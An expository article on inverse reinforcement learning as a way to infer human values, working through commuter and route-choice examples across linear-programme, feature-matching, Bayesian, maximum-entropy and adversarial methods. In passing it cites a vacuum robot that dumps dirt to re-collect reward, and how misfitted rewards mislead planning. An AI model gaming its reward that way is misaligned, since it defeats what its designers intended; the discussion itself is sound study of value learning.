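# Inverse reinforcement learning as a way to learn human values, and how inferred rewards can mislead planning

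## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why was it proposed for learning human values?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. The term also refers to methods that try to solve this problem. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for what the agent wants. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), which starts with a reward function and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward.

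Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 1998 as a way to model human and animal behaviour. Over the next two decades, he came to argue that machines could also use it to learn human values. What people do is evidence of what they want, so a machine could watch them, infer a reward and act to increase it, without anyone having to write human values in code. How well this can work depends on some mathematics, which we can introduce with the example of a commuter choosing between two roads to the office.

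### A commuter as a Markov decision process

A driver commutes to the office each morning by either the motorway or a back road. Time is divided into ten-minute steps, and she reaches the road she chose in the first step. The back road always takes two more steps. On the motorway, each step has an 80% chance of getting her to the office and a 20% chance of leaving her stuck in traffic where she is. She dislikes sitting in the car, so she receives a reward of −1 for each step until she arrives. Nothing happens after that.

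This is a Markov decision process (MDP), by far the most popular model of the demonstrator in IRL according to Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*. It has five parts:

- a set of states $S$ (home, motorway, the two halves of the back road, office);
- a set of actions $A$ (here, which road to take);
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$, also called the dynamics, which give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
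- a reward $R(s,a)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$.

"Markov" means that the chances for the next state depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is stationary if the same rule applies at every time. Following a policy produces a path, and the return of that path is the discounted sum of its rewards:

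$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t).$$

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect when starting in $s$ and following $\pi$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the reward of the next step and the discounted value of wherever that step leads:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

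Let $\gamma = 0.9$. Each step on the motorway has reward −1, and the driver is still there afterwards with probability 0.2, so the value of being on the motorway satisfies $V = -1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 \times V$, which gives $V \approx -1.22$. The start of the back road has value $-1 - 0.9 = -1.9$. Including the first step from home, taking the motorway has value $-1 + 0.9 \times (-1.22) \approx -2.10$ and taking the back road has value $-1 + 0.9 \times (-1.9) = -2.71$, so she should take the motorway. These last two numbers are action values. The action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest $Q^*$ in every state.

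### The inverse problem

In IRL, the observer does not know the driver's reward, but has the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor, and a record of mornings on which the driver took the motorway. Arora and Doshi formally define IRL as finding the reward that best explains a demonstrator's policy, or a set of paths the demonstrator followed, given an MDP without its reward. The demonstrator is the person or agent under observation.

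Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well. A penalty of 1 per step explains the mornings when the driver took the motorway, but so does a penalty of 2 per step, and so does a reward of zero everywhere, since it makes every route equally good. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy and treated it as the key issue in every version of the problem they studied. They addressed it by preferring rewards under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. This narrows the choice to one reward, but doesn't guarantee that it is the driver's own.

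### Counting visits

IRL also needs a way to describe behaviour that connects directly to return. The occupancy measure does this by recording how often a policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ normalises the numbers so that they add up to 1. The expected return is then a weighted sum of rewards:

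$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

Two policies with the same occupancies therefore earn the same return under every possible reward.

An arbitrary table of positive numbers will usually not be an occupancy measure, because visits have to come from somewhere. The Bellman flow constraint is the accounting rule. With $\mu_0(s)$ for the probability of starting in $s$, every state must satisfy

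$$\sum_a \rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} T(s \mid s',a')\,\rho_\pi(s',a').$$

The left side counts visits to $s$. The right side counts starts there plus discounted arrivals from other visits.

We can check this with a three-state chain. The agent starts in $s_0$, moves to $s_1$, then moves to $s_2$ and stays there, so $s_2$ is an absorbing state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the occupancy of $s_0$ is $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, since no state leads to it. The occupancy of $s_1$ is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The agent can reach $s_2$ from $s_1$ or from $s_2$ itself, so the occupancy $x$ of $s_2$ solves $x = 0.9\,(0.09 + x)$, which gives 0.81. The three occupancies sum to 1. A reward of 1 for each step in $s_2$ and 0 elsewhere gives a return of $0.81 / 0.1 = 8.1$, the same as summing $0.9^t$ from $t=2$ onwards.

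(A reader who turns to Arora and Doshi's survey will find this recursion for state visits with the transition printed in the wrong direction, out of $s$ where it should run into $s$. On the chain, the printed version would leave $s_2$ with no visits at all.)

The flow constraint depends on the dynamics but not on the reward. If roadworks change the odds of a traffic jam, they also change the set of occupancies that policies can achieve. A planner then has to choose from the new set using a reward fitted to behaviour in the old one.

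### What the standard set-up takes for granted

Most early IRL work, and much of what followed, relies on five assumptions. They are easy to miss because the commuter example was built to satisfy all of them.

- The dynamics are known and fixed. The observer knows the odds of a jam, the driver knows them too, and they are the same on every morning in the record.
- The policy is stationary. The driver follows one rule throughout, so she is not still learning the roads or drifting into a new habit while the observer watches.
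- The reward depends only on the current state and action. A driver who hates taking the same road two days running breaks this assumption, unless the description of the state includes yesterday's road.
- The behavioural model is known. This is the assumed link from a person's reward to her actions, without which behaviour is not evidence of anything in particular.
- Observation is full. The record shows every state and action without error, and the driver can see which state she is in.

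The behavioural model comes in two common forms. One is plain optimality, the assumption in Ng and Russell's paper. The other is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big).$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. In the commuter's case the motorway is better by about 0.61, so she takes it on about 65% of mornings if $\beta = 1$ and on about 96% if $\beta = 5$. Occasional trips down the back road then no longer rule out that she minds travel time. But the observer has to assume the exponential form, and usually the value of $\beta$ as well, rather than infer it from the data.

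Another problem comes before all five. Inverse reinforcement learning needs behavior described as states and actions, but human life isn't already divided up that way. *IRL in General Environments*, a short proposal from the alignment forums, points out that typical algorithms assume a Markov world with finitely many states. They also often leave open how to turn raw observations into a record of human actions, and which other actions the person could have taken. A mistake about the available actions can mislead the observer about what the person values. For example, if the observer's list of options includes a train that a driver has never heard of, the observer may conclude from her driving that she dislikes trains.

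Later researchers have relaxed several of these assumptions, and Arora and Doshi review methods for imperfect observation and incomplete knowledge of the dynamics. The remaining assumptions can be close enough to true on a well-instrumented task, but they are all doubtful for a person's whole life, which is where Russell eventually wanted to apply the method.

### From a learning problem to a proposal about values

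Russell's three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), proposed IRL partly as a tool for science. Nobody can directly observe the reward that a person or an animal pursues, and guessing it by hand is hard, so a method that recovers it from behaviour would be useful. Two years later, Ng and Russell kept that aim and added an engineering one, apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill by watching someone who has it.

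The argument for learning human values starts from a problem with what Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine optimises it. This works for board games, but Russell argues that people are very unlikely to state their objectives completely and correctly for the world at large, and that the more capable the machine is, the worse the consequences of whatever they leave out. In his view, a competent machine with a faulty objective is enough to cause a catastrophe, even if it develops no wishes of its own.

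Russell (2017) presented his alternative as "three simple ideas" in slides for a January 2017 conference: the robot's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human values, the robot is initially uncertain what those values are, and human behaviour is the best source of information about them. Immediately afterwards, he introduced IRL as the technique that makes the third idea workable. (He used "value function" in the slides to mean what the other agent cares about, not the $V^\pi$ of the Bellman equation.) His 2019 book *Human Compatible* replaced "values" with "preferences", which he uses broadly to cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future.

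Plain IRL was only one part of the plan. The uncertainty in the second idea is meant to keep the machine open to correction. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) built that uncertainty into a game between a human and a robot, partly in response to classical IRL, which assumes that the human acts optimally and as though nobody were learning from her. Any version of the plan still has to infer reward from behaviour, and the case for doing so rests on three claims.

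One reason is that people cannot write their values down. Even much simpler goals are hard to specify. A textbook example is a vacuum robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up, whose best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. Arora and Doshi describe a car merging onto a crowded freeway, with a reward of +1 whenever it brings its speed closer to that of the neighbouring car and −1 whenever the gap in speed widens. This reward captures one aspect of a good merge but omits keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind. A designer can add terms, but then has to weigh them against each other. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as a case where the trade-offs are hard to state. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient, gives the example of deciding exactly how much more pedestrians matter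 than stop signs. Choosing a simple target instead can have large side effects. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) cites research suggesting that YouTube's recommendations, tuned to keep people watching, helped to polarise viewers, which the engineers probably never intended.

IRL replaces the hand-set weights with weights inferred from what good drivers do. This is a real gain, but someone still has to choose the states, the actions and, in most methods, the features that the reward may depend on. Making these choices might take an afternoon or a month for a freeway merge, but when the reward has to cover everything a person might care about, it seems to be most of the original problem of specifying the reward by hand.

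The second claim is that behaviour is plentiful. Researchers already have recordings of cars' trajectories on freeway entry ramps, and Russell counts much more than this as behaviour. In his undated slides *AI: The Story So Far*, he cites "vast amounts of evidence" about what people do and what other people think of it. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he adds books and novels, which show readers the choices characters make and sometimes the reasons for them. A machine could use all this to form a general expectation about human preferences and then refine it for each individual, for instance after learning that someone is vegan.

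More data helps with only some problems. A novel doesn't label states and actions, so somebody must add those labels. The slides that present the evidence also describe humans as irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed and computationally limited, which is hard to reconcile with the behavioural models above. If the assumed link between reward and action is wrong, more data will make the observer more confident without making the inferred reward any more correct.

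The third claim, and the most important for planning, is that rewards transfer to new environments. Ng and Russell called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and Arora and Doshi trace the idea to Russell's 1998 abstract: even a small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward stays valid and at most needs extending to new states. In the commuter example, suppose roadworks raise the chance of staying stuck on the motorway from 20% to 70% per step. The value of taking the motorway from home falls from −2.10 to about −3.43, while the value of taking the back road stays at −2.71. A machine that copied the driver's policy would keep taking the motorway, but one that has her reward and knows about the roadworks would recalculate and switch to the back road.

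The calculation is sound, but it uses her actual reward. A reward function that only rewards her for choosing the motorway fits the same mornings equally well, and a planner using it would take the motorway into the jam. Abbeel and Ng (2004) prove that their algorithm's policy performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, but they note that the algorithm may never recover that reward. In an unchanged environment, the learner can therefore acquire the expert's skill without solving the harder problem of identifying the reward. This becomes a problem for transfer, because a learner can match the demonstrator's performance on familiar roads with a reward that would lead to bad choices on unfamiliar ones.

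### Copying, task goals and values

Part of the optimism about IRL comes from running together three different aims that the same algorithm can appear to serve.

The most modest goal is to copy behaviour, which means doing what the demonstrator would have done, including any mistakes. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits a policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible in the recorded states, and it needs no reward. Some researchers also use IRL for copying, because a reward combined with known dynamics can guide the learner in states the demonstrator never visited.

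Learning the goal of one task requires more. In driving, for example, the learner should do well by the driver's own standard, even if it takes a different route or the roads have changed. Someone has already defined the task, chosen the relevant features and found a skilled demonstrator. Most of the technical literature is about this aim.

Learning what a person values in general differs from both copying their behavior and learning the goal of a particular task. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, gives the example of a robot that watches someone's morning routine. The robot should conclude that coffee matters to the human, rather than start drinking coffee itself. Learning general values is also broader than learning a task goal, because there is no defined task, the relevant features could be anything, and people are not experts at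 living their own lives in the way a pilot is an expert at flying. There is also no single target for everyone. When Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* raised the worry about a universal morality for machines, Russell answered that he knows of nobody in alignment who believes in installing a single set of human values.

It is also unclear whether a reward function is the right way to represent values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values have a hierarchical structure, in which people care about some things because of others, and that a reward function flattens this onto a single scale. The function records that a person values an outcome, but not why. This hardly matters for a freeway merge. But someone who runs for her health would stop if running began to ruin her knees, and a planner could not predict that from a reward for running alone.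 A defender of IRL could reply that a richer reward, defined over health and knees, would get this right. I think that is correct in principle, but someone would still have to choose those features, because IRL does not choose them.

### Comparisons and language models

When developers of language models needed a reward that no one could write down, they mostly used comparisons instead of demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, a neural network that gives preferred answers higher scores, and then train the language model by RL to score well. Comparisons are attractive partly because they are convenient. According to lecture slides from Stanford, people find it easier to give relative preferences than ratings. Leike and colleagues (2018)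 observe in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that demonstrating what you want can be a very inefficient way to convey it, since, for example, telling a machine to make coffee every morning at 8 is much easier than making the coffee at 8 for several days while it watches. People can also recognise a better answer than they could have written, so comparisons can in principle train a model to do better than its demonstrators.

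Learning from comparisons still requires a model of human behaviour. In the usual model, the probability of choosing an answer rises exponentially with its score. This is the same form as Boltzmann rationality, and it can be wrong in similar ways.

Whether all this counts as IRL depends on how broadly one defines the term. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* calls IRL the primary paradigm of value learning for AI, which is true of practice in 2025 only if IRL includes reward models fitted to comparisons. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, use the term broadly when they review the whole field through the lens of IRL. But their table of problem settings distinguishes inverse RL, which learns a reward from a dataset of behaviour, from preference-based RL, which learns one from preferences and includes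 RLHF. Both settings start with an MDP that lacks a reward. For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. In Sun and van der Schaar's account, IRL supplies the missing reward by building one from human data wherever no rule can check the answer.

The standard assumption that the dynamics are known holds better for text generation than for driving, because the effect of appending a token to the text is known exactly. However, these dynamics don't include what a reader does with the answer.

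## How do the algorithms turn behaviour into a reward?

Every IRL algorithm needs a measure of how well a reward explains behaviour, and a way to search for rewards that score well. Ng and Russell looked for rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. Later researchers looked for rewards that lead to the same feature totals as the demonstrator's behaviour, make her recorded actions probable, or produce behaviour that a classifier can't tell from hers. Most of these algorithms are slow because they have to solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward to find out what behaviour it predicts.

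### Ng and Russell's linear programme

The simplest of Ng and Russell's algorithms starts from the complete policy, so the observer knows the action $a^*(s)$ that the demonstrator takes in every state. Let $Q_R(s,a)$ be the return, under reward $R$, from taking action $a$ once and then following her policy. Her policy is optimal exactly when no other action has a higher $Q_R$ in any state. Since $Q_R$ is a weighted sum of the rewards in the different states, each of these conditions is a linear inequality. Among the rewards that satisfy all of them, the algorithm looks for

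$$\max_R \; \sum_s \Big[ Q_R(s,a^*(s)) - \max_{a \neq a^*(s)} Q_R(s,a) \Big] \; - \; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|, \qquad |R(s)| \le R_{\max}.$$

The first sum favours rewards that make her actions clearly better than the next-best ones. The bound $R_{\max}$ stops that sum from growing without limit, and the penalty $\lambda$ pushes rewards to zero in states where they make little difference. A standard solver solves the whole problem in a single call and returns a reward for each state.

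The commuter from the previous section shows what kind of number. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, lies between −1 and 1, and is fixed at 0 in the office. She has a choice only at home, where the margin of the motorway over the back road works out as

$$0.9\left(\frac{R_{\text{motorway}}}{0.82} - R_{\text{first half}} - 0.9\,R_{\text{second half}}\right).$$

With a small $\lambda$, the best solution is +1 on the motorway and −1 on both halves of the back road, which gives a margin of 2.81. Her actual reward of −1 per step has a margin of only 0.61. The programme therefore infers that she enjoys every extra minute in a traffic jam on the motorway. As $\lambda$ grows, the programme sets the reward to zero on the second half of the back road, then on the first half, and finally on the motorway. No value of $\lambda$ makes it return her actual reward.

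Ng and Russell also treated the more realistic case in which the observer has only recorded paths to work from. In this case the algorithm needs a loop. It keeps a list of policies and finds a reward under which the recorded paths do better than every policy on the list. It then computes the best policy for that reward, adds it to the list and repeats.

### Abbeel and Ng's feature matching

Abbeel and Ng built their method around a similar loop, but gave it a different target. They describe each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$, such as speed or distance to the next car, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$ with unknown weights $w$. For any policy, the feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average:

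$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

The expected return is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, and $w$ has length at most 1, their expected returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee follows because this holds for every such $w$, including the demonstrator's own.

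The loop runs as follows:

1. Average the demonstrations to estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations $\mu_E$, and start with an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

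The algorithm returns a list of policies, some mixture of which matches the demonstrator's features to within $\varepsilon$. The weights from the last round are a by-product. They emphasise the features the learner was still worst at matching, so there is no reason to plan with them as if they were the demonstrator's priorities.

The mixture is necessary because people don't behave perfectly. Planning would produce a policy of always taking the motorway or always taking the back road, and neither matches a driver who takes the motorway on 65% of mornings. The learner has to choose between the two policies at random each morning, with a 65% chance of choosing the motorway. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected that many mixtures can match the same features, and that feature matching gives no rule for picking one.

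### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) replaced the single best reward with a probability for every reward. They begin with a prior $P(R)$, which expresses what the observer thinks before seeing any data, and update it using the Boltzmann model of choice. After observing actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ in states $s_1, s_2, \dots$, the posterior probability of a reward is

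$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_i \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_R(s_i,a_i)\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_R(s_i,b)\big)},$$

where $Q^*_R$ is the optimal action value under $R$.

Suppose the observer thinks the commuter's reward for each step in the car is equally likely to be 0, −1 or −4. She then takes the motorway on nine mornings out of ten. With $\beta = 1$, the posterior probabilities are about 2%, 16% and 82%. The all-zero reward makes any behaviour optimal, but it now fits badly because it predicts that she is equally likely to take either route each morning. The answer also depends on the assumed $\beta$. If the observer had set $\beta = 4$, a reward of −1 would have fitted exactly as well as −4 does here, since the data only constrain the product of $\beta$ and the reward.

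Three candidates can be checked by hand, but a realistic set of rewards is too large to enumerate. Ramachandran and Amir therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. At each step, the algorithm proposes a small change to the current reward, recomputes the optimal values, and accepts the change with a probability that depends on how much better or worse the new reward explains the data. After many steps, the visited rewards form a sample from the posterior.

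The method returns this sample of rewards, which a learner can average and use for planning. Because return is a weighted sum of rewards, the best policy for the average reward also has the highest expected return over the whole posterior, provided that the dynamics stay the same. The sample also shows how uncertain the inference is, which a linear programme cannot do. However, the method must solve a planning problem at every step of the walk.

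### Three equally good paths

Ziebart and colleagues found a flaw in this choice model. For example, a driver might cross town by any of three routes that she likes equally well. One turn at the first junction puts her on route A. The other turn leads to a second junction, where routes B and C separate.

Under the Boltzmann model, she chooses turn by turn. Both options at the first junction lead to an equally good route, so each gets probability 1/2. At the second junction, B and C split the remaining half and get 1/4 each. Route A is therefore twice as likely as B, although she has no preference between them. The probabilities also depend on the direction of travel. If all three routes reach the destination by separate roads, she faces all three at a single junction on the way back, and each gets 1/3.

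In inverse reinforcement learning, the harm comes from running the model backwards to infer rewards from choices. Suppose drivers really do take each route a third of the time. Then two thirds of them make the turn towards B and C, twice as many as make the other turn. An observer using the Boltzmann model at $\beta = 1$ can explain this only by concluding that B and C are better than A by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. This spurious preference is larger than the 0.61 that separates the motorway from the back road in the commuter's problem. With ten equally good routes behind the shared turn instead of two, it would be $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$.

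Routes compete for probability only with the alternatives at each junction, not with routes that branched off earlier. As a result, the route with the highest reward may not be the most probable, and routes with equal rewards can have different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues call this label bias, a term from the study of sequence models in machine learning.

### Maximum entropy over whole paths

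Their remedy assigns probabilities to whole paths at once. They keep Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the model should match the demonstrator's feature totals. Out of all the path distributions that do this, they choose the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ stands for a path. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread, so the chosen distribution favours no path beyond what the matching requires. When the dynamics involve no chance, it has the form

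$$P(\zeta \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(w)},$$

where $f_\zeta$ is the total of each feature along the path and $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards now have equal probabilities, so A, B and C get 1/3 each.

The algorithm searches for the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable. The slope of the log-probability is the demonstrator's average feature totals minus the totals the model predicts. If she travels fewer miles on small roads than the model predicts, the algorithm lowers the weight on small roads. When the dynamics are deterministic, the log-probability has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck, so following the slope upward leads to the best fit.

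Listing every path through a real road network is impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this with two sweeps through the states in each round of the loop. The backward sweep starts from the ends of paths and computes, for each state, the total weight of all the paths that lead on from it. The ratios of these totals give the probability of each action. The forward sweep follows those probabilities from the start and counts expected visits to each state, which determine the expected feature totals. The algorithm then adjusts the feature weights and repeats. It returns the fitted weights and a single policy with random choices, so it doesn't need a mixture of policies.

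Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) pointed out in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the published version of the two sweeps only approximates the visit counts, which Ziebart confirmed to them. Their exact version also handles demonstrations of different lengths, and it recovered rewards better in their experiments. Anyone comparing a new method with "maximum entropy IRL" should therefore check which version the comparison used.

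### Luck, choice and the soft Bellman equation

Dynamics with chance in them cause a more serious problem. For this case Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each path's weight by the probability of its chance events, and justified the step with the simplifying assumption that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Snoswell and colleagues gave the formula a firmer basis. They proved that it is the distribution that stays as close as possible to what the dynamics alone would produce, while still matching the demonstrator's features. (They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far one distribution is from another.)

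Even when derived rigorously, the formula treats luck as if it were partly a choice. Mornings when the motorway is clear have a higher return, so the formula makes them more probable, although the driver has no control over traffic. With the original 20% chance of staying stuck per step, this hardly matters. At $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the path formula predicts that the driver takes the motorway on 66% of mornings, compared with 65% in the Boltzmann model. After the roadworks, when the chance of staying stuck rises to 70%, the path formula still predicts 50%, while the Boltzmann model predicts 33%. The path formula also implies that she gets stuck on only 32% of her motorway mornings, compared with 70% under the actual dynamics.

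Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) removed this optimism with maximum causal entropy. They measure only the entropy of the person's actions, each one given what she could know when she took it. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the resulting recursion for problems with a fixed end. With a discount factor, it becomes the soft Bellman equation:

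$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a),$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big).$$

The path formula averages the exponentiated values of the possible next states and then takes the logarithm, so one lucky outcome can dominate. The causal version fixes this by averaging the values themselves, as an ordinary planner does. When the dynamics are deterministic, each action has only one possible next state, so the two versions agree.

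An optimal planner values a state by its best action. The soft Bellman equation instead uses the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the action values, and is otherwise the same. The result is never below the value of the best action, and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. At home, the commuter's two options are worth −2.10 and −2.71, and the soft value of being at home is −1.66. This is higher than the value of her best option because it includes a bonus for the entropy of her choice. Someone who follows the soft Bellman equation maximises return plus entropy, which is why many papers call this entropy-regularised IRL.

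The soft value also explains where label bias comes from. At the second junction the driver has two routes worth $r$ each, so the soft value of that junction is $\log(e^r + e^r) = r + \ln 2$. At the first junction, the shared turn is therefore better than route A by $\ln 2$, and she takes it with probability 2/3. Each route then has probability 1/3, so choosing one turn at a time doesn't cause the bias. The bias arises because the Boltzmann model treats her choice at the current junction as noisy, but values each turn as though she would choose perfectly from then on.

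Maximum causal entropy IRL uses the same loop as the earlier method. For the current weights, it solves the soft Bellman equation by applying it repeatedly, which always converges to a single solution when $\gamma < 1$. It then computes expected visits under the resulting policy, compares the feature totals with the demonstrator's, and adjusts the weights. It returns the weights and a stochastic policy.

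### When routes overlap

Researchers who study route choice have the opposite complaint, that maximum entropy gives too much weight to routes that overlap. Suppose routes B and C are the same road except for which side of the last roundabout they use. Most drivers would consider them one route with a trivial variation. Mai and colleagues argue that the sensible prediction is then close to 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C, the numbers Ziebart and colleagues set out to avoid. Maximum entropy instead gives each route 1/3, because it counts B and C as two full alternatives.

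This too distorts inferred rewards. If drivers split 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, A is twice as popular as B, so the maximum entropy model at unit noise assigns A a reward $\ln 2$ higher than B's. This spurious preference is the same size as the one from the Boltzmann model but has the opposite sign.

In the maximum entropy model, the ratio between the probabilities of two paths depends only on the rewards of those two paths. Econometricians call this property independence from irrelevant alternatives. Adding a third path that nearly duplicates one of the two leaves the ratio unchanged, although the new path should take most of its probability from the one it resembles.

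Mai and colleagues generalise the model by giving each state a number $\mu(s)$ that sets how much the variety of options beyond that state counts. In the three-route example, if $\mu$ is the number for the shared road, that road is worth $r + \mu \ln 2$, and the probability of route A becomes

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{\mu}}.$$

With $\mu = 1$, this gives the maximum entropy answer of 1/3. The answer rises to about 0.41 at $\mu = 0.5$ and approaches 1/2 as $\mu$ approaches 0. The loop is much the same as before, but it now fits and returns the values $\mu(s)$ as well as the reward weights. The generalised model predicted routes somewhat better on taxi trips that were not used for fitting.

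However, the extra freedom makes preferences harder to infer. If drivers split 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 between the three routes, any $\mu$ between 0 and 1 fits perfectly as long as A is better by $\mu \ln 2$. Drivers' choices on a single trip therefore can't show whether they prefer A or treat the other two routes as near-duplicates. To learn $\mu$, Mai and colleagues had to make it depend on features of the road network and fit that relationship across many trips. In the taxi data, these features were the numbers of links that enter and leave each state. The observer needs a theory of how people group their options to infer much about their preferences from the data.

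### Adversarial methods that match occupancy measures

Feature matching compares behaviour through a list of features that somebody has to choose. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, compares the entire occupancy measure instead. It trains two models against each other. One is the learner's policy $\pi$. The other is a classifier $D(s,a)$, which receives a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the demonstrator and not from the learner. The objective is

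$$\min_\pi \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big],$$

where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the occupancy measures of the demonstrator and the learner. For a perfectly trained classifier, this expression is, up to constants, a distance between the two occupancy measures, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Minimising it pulls the learner's visits towards the demonstrator's.

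In each round, the learner collects new data by acting in the environment. The algorithm updates the classifier to distinguish this data from the demonstrations, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to improve the policy, rewarding states and actions that the classifier labels as the demonstrator's. The approach doesn't require a model of the dynamics, because the learner samples them by acting. It also doesn't require hand-picked features. This makes it attractive for robots with cameras and many joints.

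GAIL returns a policy, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains why its classifier's output does not also work as a reward. The log-odds of an ideal classifier equal $\log\big(\rho_E(s,a)/\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)$, which compares the expert's behaviour with the learner's current behaviour. Suppose a commuter takes the motorway on 65% of mornings and the back road on the rest, while the learner still chooses each half the time. The classifier's log-odds are +0.26 for the motorway and −0.36 for the back road. Once the learner also reaches 65%, both are zero. Because this signal vanishes when training succeeds, it is not a lasting measure of what the driver wants, and a planner that uses such a ratio as a reward can go badly wrong.

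Fu, Luo and Levine tried to recover a real reward from the same contest in their 2017 method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). They set the classifier's log-odds for each step to a score $f$ minus the logarithm of the learner's own probability of taking that action. The score must have the form

$$f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The loop is like GAIL's, but at the end the algorithm returns $g$ as the reward. $h$ is meant to absorb everything that concerns future value, leaving the immediate reward in $g$. Kang shows that when the match is perfect, $f$ equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability, which an observer could have estimated by counting her actions. The algorithm's useful contribution is therefore to split $f$ into $g$ and $h$, and the split is correct only under restrictive conditions, including a reward that depends on the state alone and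 deterministic dynamics. The commuter example violates the second condition because traffic jams occur by chance.

Both methods also need to run the learner's partly trained policy in the environment, which is risky when the environment includes patients or traffic. Training the policy and classifier against each other can be unstable, so that training cycles or settles on a poor solution.

### The same model in economics

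Economists had been solving nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rust (1987) studied how the maintenance manager of a bus company decided when to replace engines, and estimated the costs under which those decisions made sense. Rust's model explains irregular behaviour differently from maximum entropy. In each period, every action has a reward $R(s,a)$ plus a random shock that the decision-maker sees and the economist doesn't, and the decision-maker picks the best action without error.

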